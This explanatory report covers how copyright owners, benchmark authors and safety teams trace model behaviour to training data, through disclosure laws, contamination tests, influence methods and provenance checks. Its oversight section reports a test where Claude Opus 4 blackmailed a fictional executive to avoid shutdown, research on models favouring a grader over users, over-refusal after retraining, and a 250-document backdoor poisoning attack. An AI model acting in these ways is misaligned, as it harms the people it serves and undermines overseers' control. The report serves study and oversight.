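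The Courier might well appear in a large provider's summary. Most websites contain little text, so a newspaper with thousands of articles could easily rank in the top tenth. If a crawler had visited 20 million domains, the list would have two million entries. A small developer's list would be much shorter and probably wouldn't include a local newspaper. Each entry covers a whole site, so a listing wouldn't confirm that the flood article survived the developer's filtering. If the Courier weren't listed, the article could still have come from a site that had copied it.

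Developers argue that more detail would reveal trade secrets, because models differ partly in the data chosen for them and how it is mixed. Rights holders want information about individual works, and PPC Land reports that European creative organisations rejected the implementing measures as inadequate. The summary is probably most useful as a starting point. For instance, if it named a public web archive, the newspaper could search there for its article.

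California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate size, whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. OpenAI's summary under this law is very general. The Courier would learn little from it beyond the fact that the training data contained some copyrighted works, which the newspaper could safely have assumed.

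Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025. It argued that the law forces it to give away trade secrets without compensation, violates its freedom of speech by compelling it to publish information, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI hadn't identified specific trade secrets that compliance would reveal. The vagueness complaint has some merit, since "high-level summary" gives a developer little guidance. But the same vagueness weakens the complaint about secrecy, because a developer can apparently comply without naming the datasets its competitors would most like to know about.

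Another California bill, AB 412, introduced in 2025, would require developers to document the copyrighted material they knew they had used and to give owners a way to ask whether their works were included. A later version focused on works registered with the US Copyright Office and used digital fingerprints to match an owner's file with the training data. Under that version, the Courier could learn whether the developer had used its article if it had registered the article and the fingerprints could still match copies with small differences.

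EFF objects that developers couldn't comply. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something down, so almost every web page is a protected work, and no register lists all the owners. This is a convincing objection to a duty to list every copyrighted work and its owner. It is much weaker against a duty to answer a question about a text that the owner supplies, since a phrase index like infini-gram's makes the search almost instant. EFF also fears that the cost would drive out start-ups and leave the field to the largest companies. Storing a phrase index is a modest expense for a company that can afford to train a large model, but it could be a burden for a small one that only finetunes.

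Some difficulties would remain. A developer that finetunes someone else's model may have no access to the pre-training data. A matching phrase may come from a quotation that the law permits, and a paraphrase may produce no match. It is also unclear who should be allowed to search, because a fraudster could claim to own the Courier's article, and a search tool open to anyone could reveal personal information in the data.

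Under the proposed federal TRAIN Act, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could ask a court clerk to issue a subpoena, without filing a full lawsuit. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the works it had used, or records that identified them with certainty. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

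Of these rules, the subpoena would give the Courier the most direct answer about its article, and the 14 matching words should help to establish the good-faith belief. The subpoena also carries the greatest risk of misuse. It resembles one that copyright owners already use to identify people accused of sharing files online, which civil-liberties groups have long criticised because a clerk issues it without a judge first examining the claim. The danger to the public is smaller here because the owner would be asking a company about its data, not about an internet user's identity, but many speculative requests could still be expensive for small developers. Limiting each request to a specific text, with the suspicious output attached, would reduce that problem.

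The subpoena would also depend on the developer having kept its records. A developer that had deleted its training data before the request arrived, and had never recorded which pages the data contained, couldn't identify the article. To make the right to ask effective, lawmakers would also have to require developers to keep the data, or at least a searchable index of it, for as long as the model remains in use.

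## Finding out whether a model has seen the test questions

Like copyright owners, people who write benchmarks (standard sets of questions that measure what models can do) need to know whether a developer trained a model on their work. A benchmark score is evidence of ability only if the model had to work out the answers. If the questions or answers were in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the model may have memorized them.

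The scores also affect safety decisions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from new models. Inflated scores on a test of dangerous skills would make a developer too cautious, but on a test of safe behaviour they could lead it to release a harmful model.

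### What can leak

GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, has a question about a woman called Janet. Her ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. Training data could contain this question in several forms:

| In the training data | What the model can learn | Would a search for shared wording find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The wording, but not the answer | Yes |
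| The question with "$18" | The answer | Yes |
| A paraphrase with the answer | The answer, attached to different words | Usually not |
| A forum post about how to solve it | The method, and perhaps the answer | Only if the post quotes the question |

Some overlap between a test and the training data is harmless. If someone wrote a reading test based on the Courier's flood article, a search would find the article in the training data of many models, even if the questions and answers weren't there. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) searched 55 billion tokens of web text for benchmark questions and found matches for 2% to 3% of them. Most of the matching pages were source material, such as WikiHow articles, rather than answer keys. The search covered a small sample of each year's pages, so it couldn't rule out contamination.

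### Searching for shared wording

Developers usually try to remove benchmark questions before training by looking for shared runs of text, called n-grams. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3's developers treated 13 shared words in a row as contamination, while GPT-4's used 50 shared characters. A short threshold flags coincidental matches. Yang and colleagues found two unrelated algebra questions with the same four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), which together run to more than 50 characters.

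Filters that look only for long matches miss reworded questions. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the duck question. "Lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day", and "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four" became "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily". The two versions share at most four words in a row, or about 25 characters, so neither filter would remove the new version, although the arithmetic and the answer are the same. Finetuning Llama 2 13B on reworded test questions raised its GSM8K score from 28.7% to 95.3%. This is an extreme case, because the model trained on a rewording of the test itself.

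*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for rewordings that had entered training data naturally. The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data for texts similar in meaning to benchmark problems, then had a language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python programming, had at least one equivalent in the data, as did 76% of problems in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. The 13-word filter would have removed about 6% of the CodeForces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP matches.

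However, their definition of an equivalent is broad and includes any training example that states a more general version of the task or supplies the key idea. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that a developer has no good reason to remove from the training data. The MBPP result may therefore be due more to how ordinary the questions are than to leaks.

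### The order test

Outsiders who can get token probabilities can use the order of the questions as a marker. A benchmark's creators usually publish the questions in one file, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, calculate the log probability of the whole file in its published order, then shuffle the questions *m* times and calculate it again each time:

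p-value = (1 + number of shuffled orders with a higher log probability) / (*m* + 1)

Getting very small p-values would take a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It divides the file into about 50 blocks and measures how much higher the model scores each block's published order than its shuffled orders, on average. A standard t-test then checks whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

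Both versions assume that every order of the questions was equally likely before publication. If the creators numbered the questions or put similar ones together, a model could assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen the file. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, were not in random order. As a check, they ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature. Benchmark creators could avoid this problem by shuffling the questions before publication and saying so.

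To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on data that included known test sets. The test missed all three sets inserted once and found all seven inserted ten or more times. It started to work reliably at about four copies. The test then found little sign of contamination in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two older models. Oren and colleagues conclude that these models had probably not seen most of the test sets more than two to ten times. The result can't rule out fewer exposures, and the test would also miss paraphrases, or questions that a model saw one at a time in a different order.

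### Finishing the question

With text output alone, an investigator can cut a question short and see whether the model finishes it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with several mathematics benchmarks. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of the question exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown |
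|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The last two benchmarks appeared after both models, so they serve as controls. The models could sometimes guess the ending of a control question when shown 80% of it, but never when shown 60%. Qwen's 54.6% on MATH-500 with 60% shown is therefore strong evidence of contamination. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after reading only the first 60% of each.

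This contamination had already misled researchers. Several teams had reported that Qwen2.5 improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. Wu and colleagues saw the same improvement on MATH-500 but not on newly generated arithmetic problems. They concluded that the training had mainly helped the model recall memorised answers.

In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran a longer version of this test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from public projects. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details of the solution. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their official fixes. Given only one problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact pattern for checking usernames that the official fix had introduced, and the line number where it belonged.

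GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. According to the model's reasoning, the setting had probably been added in a particular version of the software, a fact found in the published release notes. In this case, the model seems to have benefited from a discussion of the solution, which a search for the question would have missed.

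OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its audit is good evidence that the three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published only selected examples and no estimate of how many points the scores had gained. A positive result like this is a reason to doubt a score, but it doesn't show what the score would have been if the model hadn't seen the material.

### Old questions against new ones

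To measure the inflation, an investigator can write new questions of the same difficulty and compare a model's scores on the old and new sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 questions that people wrote to match GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people were shown five questions and asked to pick the one new one, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In timed tests, people solved slightly more of the new questions than the old ones, so the new set was not harder.

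Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even a model with a clear drop could have real ability. Phi-2 did 6% worse but still solved more than half of the new questions.

Auditors can check for contamination by rewording the old questions, which takes less work than writing new ones but can miss most of the contamination. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) finetuned four models on 100 questions in their published wording. The models' accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording. It also rose by 19 points on paraphrases they had never seen, because they had learned the answers well enough to recognise the questions in other words. An audit that compared the two scores would detect only 6 of the 25 points.

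Opoku and Banahene also audited five open models on two benchmarks and found no sign that the models did better on the published wording. They acknowledge that this result is only weak evidence about contamination as a whole. Their rule for declaring contamination was also insensitive, detecting a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of simulated audits.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 public models by their scores on original questions and again by their scores on paraphrases. The rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This comparison has the same limitation, because if models carry their advantage over to paraphrases, both rankings will contain it. A ranking based on newly written questions had a correlation of 0.972 with the original, which is better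 evidence that contamination rarely changes the broad order. Contamination could still matter to a buyer choosing between two models with nearly equal scores.

Testing models on new questions also revealed a kind of cheating that testing them on paraphrases missed. Xiao and Cheng examined models that others had deliberately finetuned on paraphrased test questions. These models scored slightly lower on the original wording than on the paraphrases, so the usual comparison, which looks for higher scores on the original wording, did not flag them. But they scored 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on new questions.

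### How much scores rise, and how the effect fades

Researchers can measure the effect directly by adding test questions to the training data themselves. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into web text and kept other questions out. These are the scores for two models trained on about 20 tokens per weight:

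| Model | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion weights | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Most recent models train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, and training on more new text weakens the effect of having seen the test questions. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an early Ai2 model, and its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, only about 2 points of that gain remained. In a smaller model, even the effect of 144 copies disappeared with enough further training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated that experiment with a different model and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies remained detectable.

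Contamination affects scores differently on benchmarks that require a written solution, because the model has to reproduce many tokens without an error. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models from scratch with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in the training data (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026). Ten copies barely changed the scores, but about 100 copies raised them nearly to the maximum. The gains disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

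That seems to contradict Opoku and Banahene, whose models kept most of their gains on paraphrases. A likely reason for the difference is that Schaeffer and colleagues' models had at most 344 million weights and could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination, so they could only recite memorised solutions. A more capable model can recognise a familiar problem when it is reworded.

Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned models on data containing reworded test questions at a realistic rate, about four in every 10,000 training examples. This raised scores on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, by 10 to 11 points, even on questions whose rewordings the models had not seen. The team generated the rewordings because they found no MuSR equivalents in the data they searched, so the result doesn't measure how inflated Olmo 3's own MuSR score is.

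### Leaks late in training and during the test

Contamination in post-training has less time to fade, and it can happen by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, was in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data word for word. Ai2 has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because Ai2 publishes its data.

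If test questions were used in a closed model's reinforcement learning, the leak is hard to detect. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, not for predicting a particular text, so it doesn't leave the unusually high probabilities that most membership tests look for. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which existing tests did little better than guessing. It proposes a test that asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. The test compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may be stuck on a method that training rewarded, though a problem with only one sensible solution could also produce similar patterns. The new test improved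 the AUC by up to 30%.

A model with web access may find the answers during the test, which *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) treats separately from contamination in training. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six medical benchmarks to test systems that search the web in many steps before answering. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams, one system found pages with the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam benchmark.

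Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks raised overall scores by up to 4%. The increase is modest, partly because the systems could answer many of the questions anyway. An auditor can find these leaks in a log of the systems' searches and the pages they visited. Testers can prevent them by blocking the pages or running the test offline.

### Private and newly written tests

Questions that nobody has published avoid most of these problems, but good ones are expensive to produce. Of the 2,108 questions first written for GSM1k, 1,375 passed the quality checks. New tests can also be faulty. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, in some cases because the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI now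 wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting them from public projects.

Private questions don't stay entirely private, because testing a closed model means sending them to its provider. Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore kept a few extra questions that they never sent. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if open models mastered it. Publishing the questions later lets outsiders check them for errors, but the test's owner then needs a new set.

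Investigators can't correct old scores by testing a model on new questions if the model is no longer available. They then have to rely on saved outputs and whatever training data the developer kept. For future models, if the developer keeps a training record, investigators could also search it for the test questions.

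## Tracing unwanted behaviour for oversight

Training data can teach a model to do things its developer never wanted, such as giving dangerous advice, and a safety team or regulator will then want to find the data responsible. Unlike the Courier, they can change the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour stops, provided the developer cooperates. Retraining is often affordable for finetuning data, but rarely for pre-training data.

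### Remove and retrain

Suppose the flood chatbot sometimes tells people that they can safely drive through floodwater. An investigator could trace this advice in six steps:

1. Define the behaviour in a way that others can measure, such as the share of bad answers to 500 fixed questions about driving in floods.
2. Score every training example for how much it may have contributed, using phrase search, influence scores or another method.
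3. Read the highest-scoring examples to see whether they could plausibly teach the behaviour.
4. Remove or rewrite them.
5. Retrain from the same checkpoint with the same settings. As a control, train another model after removing the same number of random examples.
6. Test both models on new questions of the same kind, and check that their other abilities haven't suffered.

If 20% of the original model's answers contained bad advice, compared with 19% after the random removal and 6% after the targeted one, the examples removed in the targeted removal probably caused most of the bad advice. The investigator should train each version several times because results can vary by chance between training runs.

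Ai2 used a simpler version of this procedure to correct a false statement. Its Olmo 2 13B model wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. A model can't look up this date in its weights, so it repeats what it learned from its training text. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* reports that Ai2 used its search tool to trace the claim to post-training data and refined the 32B model as a result. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* also attributes the error to finetuning examples.

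Phrase search works well for an error like this because the false statement has recognisable wording. But a correct answer from the 32B model wouldn't show that the data had caused the error, since that model also differed in other ways. It was larger, and Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* describes other changes to its post-training, including a different reinforcement-learning method. To show that the data was the cause, Ai2 would have had to retrain the 13B model without the suspect examples. A regulator assigning blame would need this test, though a developer fixing a mistake may not.

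### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

Many unwanted behaviours have no characteristic wording. A chatbot can be hostile in many ways, and tracing one hostile answer may lead to training examples that only share its topic. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the trait itself.

Concept Influence uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by subtracting the average activations for ordinary answers from the average for malicious ones. The method replaces the log probability of an answer in the usual influence formula with the strength of the answer's activations along this direction. The resulting score estimates how much each training example strengthened the trait.

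In one test, a finetuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence scores traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence traced it to examples about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, which were more closely related to the malice in the answer.

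Kowal and colleagues finetuned models on four datasets. Half the examples in each were harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or extreme opinions, depending on the dataset. They removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, which reduced malicious answers more with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence scores on all four datasets. They also trained models on only the highest-scoring examples. For insecure code, this produced a malice score about ten times as high as training on the full dataset, where the harmless examples had diluted the effect.

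A faster method measures only how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction, without using gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, probably because a wrong sum doesn't look malicious, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse.

On a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, however, the shortcut did best. Finetuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Finetuning on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. All of these malice scores are low, so this test provides little evidence about severe misbehaviour.

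### A safety problem in preference data

The four datasets were built to cause unwanted behaviour, whereas *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced a problem that arose by accident in Olmo 2 7B. After supervised finetuning, the model refused harmful requests, such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. After the next stage of training, it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

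That next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Goodfire took 150 harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards, and calculated the average difference in activations between the refusals and the answers. It then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

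Goodfire changed the data in three ways, repeated DPO each time, and tested the new models on 120 other requests:

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data generated by the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

The first result is the best evidence that the pairs helped to cause the behaviour, because swapping the answers also trains the model to do the opposite. Removing the 30,000 pairs didn't hurt the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions, or make it refuse more harmless requests. Once Goodfire had found the direction to look for, ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having another language model judge every pair. Both alternatives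 reduced the behaviour less at this scale, although they did better when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs.

The last result suggests a way to investigate synthetic data with less work. If developers record which model wrote each example, an auditor can test each model's examples as a group before looking for individual ones.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

Deleting influential training examples doesn't always work. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues compared deleting such examples with doubling their weight in training and with keeping the questions but rewriting the answers. They studied whether four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC influence scores to pick the examples that should most encourage this behaviour and those that should most discourage it. Each group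 made up 2.5% of the finetuning data.

Deleting examples and doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers had much larger effects in the intended direction. The same pattern appeared when Luo and colleagues studied refusal of harmful requests in Olmo 2 7B. The table shows safety scores on one set of harmful prompts, where the unmodified model scored 0.792 and higher is safer:

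| Change | Examples predicted to encourage refusal | Examples predicted to discourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting either group gave the same score, so the influence scores didn't predict the effect of deletion. If they had, deleting the first group would have made the model less safe and deleting the second would have made it safer. The bottom row also shows that choosing examples by influence isn't always necessary, because rewriting random examples as compliance did almost as much damage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the first group as refusals, the model's score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.516 to 0.252, which suggests that it had started refusing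 too much.

Rewriting can therefore repair a model without showing what caused the problem. If an investigator rewrites the flood chatbot's examples about driving and the bad advice stops, the original examples may still have been harmless. Deleting the examples tests the cause more directly, but even if the bad advice continues, they may have contributed to it. The model may have learned the same thing from other examples, as with the 41 copies of the Courier's article, or finetuning may bring out a behaviour that the model had already learned in pre-training.

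Deletion may have worked better for Goodfire because it removed about 8% of the data instead of 2.5%, and because each preference pair directly contrasted compliance with refusal. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether these were the reasons.

A developer may want to block unwanted behaviour until it can retrain the model. *DebugLM* (2026) describes training a model to associate its behaviour with tags for its data sources. If the developer puts a source's tag in the prompt, the model will refuse requests related to that source. The source's influence remains in the weights, so the block works only as long as the developer controls the prompt.

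### Looking for trouble before training

Remove-and-retrain starts with a behaviour that someone has already noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If a feature is more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, training will probably strengthen it.

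They tested this on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3. For broad features of the answers, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each feature changed when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data. For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for unfamiliar prompts.

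The analysis found examples that rewarded compliance with harmful requests presented as fiction. It also found problems that few people would think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that training on Dolci made the model add more links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive topics. The model also began to praise nonsensical theories about physics. Goodfire could prevent the loss of safety by changing the data or the training, but its fixes only partly removed the invented links and the praise.

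*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports something similar in Olmo 3 7B. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised finetuning and weaker during DPO. Sun and colleagues could also predict the changes during DPO from the data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

### Data that looks harmless

Step 3 of the procedure assumes that a person reading the responsible examples will notice something wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this assumption can fail. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they finetuned a second copy of the original model on the lists. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. In a similar experiment, finetuning on numbers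 from a malicious model made another model give malicious answers.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. This fits the paper's mathematical explanation that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output pulls its weights in the same direction, whatever the output is about. Neither a phrase search for "owl" nor a human reader would find anything in the lists. Removing the whole dataset and retraining would still expose it as the source, and the record of which model generated the data would be a good reason to try this.

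Deliberate attacks can also be very hard to find. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If all documents were about the same length, a reader who checked 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding one of the 250.

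An investigator who knows the trigger can easily find these documents by searching for it, but one who doesn't can't make the model misbehave and so has no behaviour to trace. Influence scores for single documents may not help much, since removing one of the 250 would leave 249. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a more complicated one in a much larger model.

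### When a reward is the source

Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a model's own answers score well, so an unwanted behaviour may come from the scoring even if no training document contains it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a detailed example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". It then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

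The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI later found many mentions of the creatures in the finetuning data for GPT-5.5. The company thinks earlier models' answers had carried the habit into that data. An auditor who searched only the finetuning data would have found these mentions and could have mistaken a result of the problem for its cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool. The comparison of rewards is persuasive evidence that the reward caused the habit, although OpenAI didn't report retraining the same model without the reward as a control.

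Unwanted behaviour can also come from gaps in training. In a test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut it down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) attributes this to science fiction in the training data. Anthropic attributes it more to gaps in safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Adding tools to those chats, even though the tasks didn't require them, substantially reduced the misbehaviour. So did training on new documents written by a language model. Neither result identifies the original source of the behaviour. To test the science-fiction explanation properly, Anthropic would have to pre-train a model without the stories.

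Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to pursue whatever it expects the grader to reward. In July 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported a test for this. They finetuned versions of a model on synthetic documents that described the grader as wanting one thing and users or developers as wanting another, then observed which preference each version followed. Versions from later in reinforcement learning followed the grader's preference more often. The test can show that a stage of training encouraged this tendency, but not which of the model's many attempts did so.

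Auditors investigating such cases need the tasks, the scoring rules and samples of the model's attempts throughout training, because a list of datasets would not have let anyone trace the goblins.

### Tracing one model to another

A behaviour or a memorised text may also come from an older model. If the flood chatbot's developer secretly built it on someone else's model, the developer's records wouldn't contain the Courier's article.

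An investigator who has both models' weights can test for this. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and reordering them along with their connections doesn't affect the output. Unit 17 in a finetuned copy usually resembles unit 17 in the original, whereas in two models trained separately from random weights, any such resemblance would be chance. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) shuffle one model's units many times and count how often a shuffled version matches the other model as closely as the unshuffled one. The count gives a p-value, as in the test that shuffles benchmark questions.

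The first test, applied to all 210 pairs among 21 open models, correctly identified every related pair. A developer could defeat it by shuffling a model's units before release, so a second test matches units by their activations. The second test doesn't give an exact p-value, but it can detect a relationship even when someone has retrained some of the layers.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model descends from another without access to the suspect model's weights. The effect of training text fades as training continues, so if the probabilities a suspect model assigns to the original developer's training texts follow the random order in which the developer used them, the suspect model is very probably a descendant. The test requires a record of that order, which is another reason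 for developers to keep one.

These tests are designed to detect copied weights, not distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Some of the most specific public evidence comes from account records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

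Such records can show that someone collected answers on a large scale, if the accounts are correctly linked to the companies, which outsiders can't easily check. But they don't show how much of the material went into a particular model or how much it helped. Reuters reported in November that one US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Only training the same model with and without the collected answers could settle how much they helped.

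Similar style is weak evidence, because the web is full of chatbot answers that any crawler can collect. A model that calls itself Claude may have picked up the name from those answers. Random markers in the answers would be stronger evidence, for the same reason that a random code in the Courier's article would be.

### Who can run these tests

Goodfire could investigate Olmo because Ai2 had published almost everything the work required. Ai2 (2026) lists the individual preferred and rejected answers, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, says there that the team could change one part of the training process and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints. For closed models, usually only the developer can make such comparisons.

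Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers where their training data came from and how they selected it, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand to see it. The office can also request further information and evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The act doesn't expressly give the office a right to a copy of a general-purpose model's training data. For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, national authorities are due to have access to the training datasets once those rules apply. Independent auditors have no general right to the documentation or the datasets, and depend on what a developer agrees to show them.

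A regulator could require the developer to retrain the flood chatbot twice, once without the suspect examples and once without an equal number of random ones, and then question both models itself. It wouldn't necessarily need to hold the data or own the computers. The developer shouldn't see the questions in advance, since it could train the models to answer them. The regulator would also need evidence that the two runs used the stated data, which signed training records and replayed updates would help provide.
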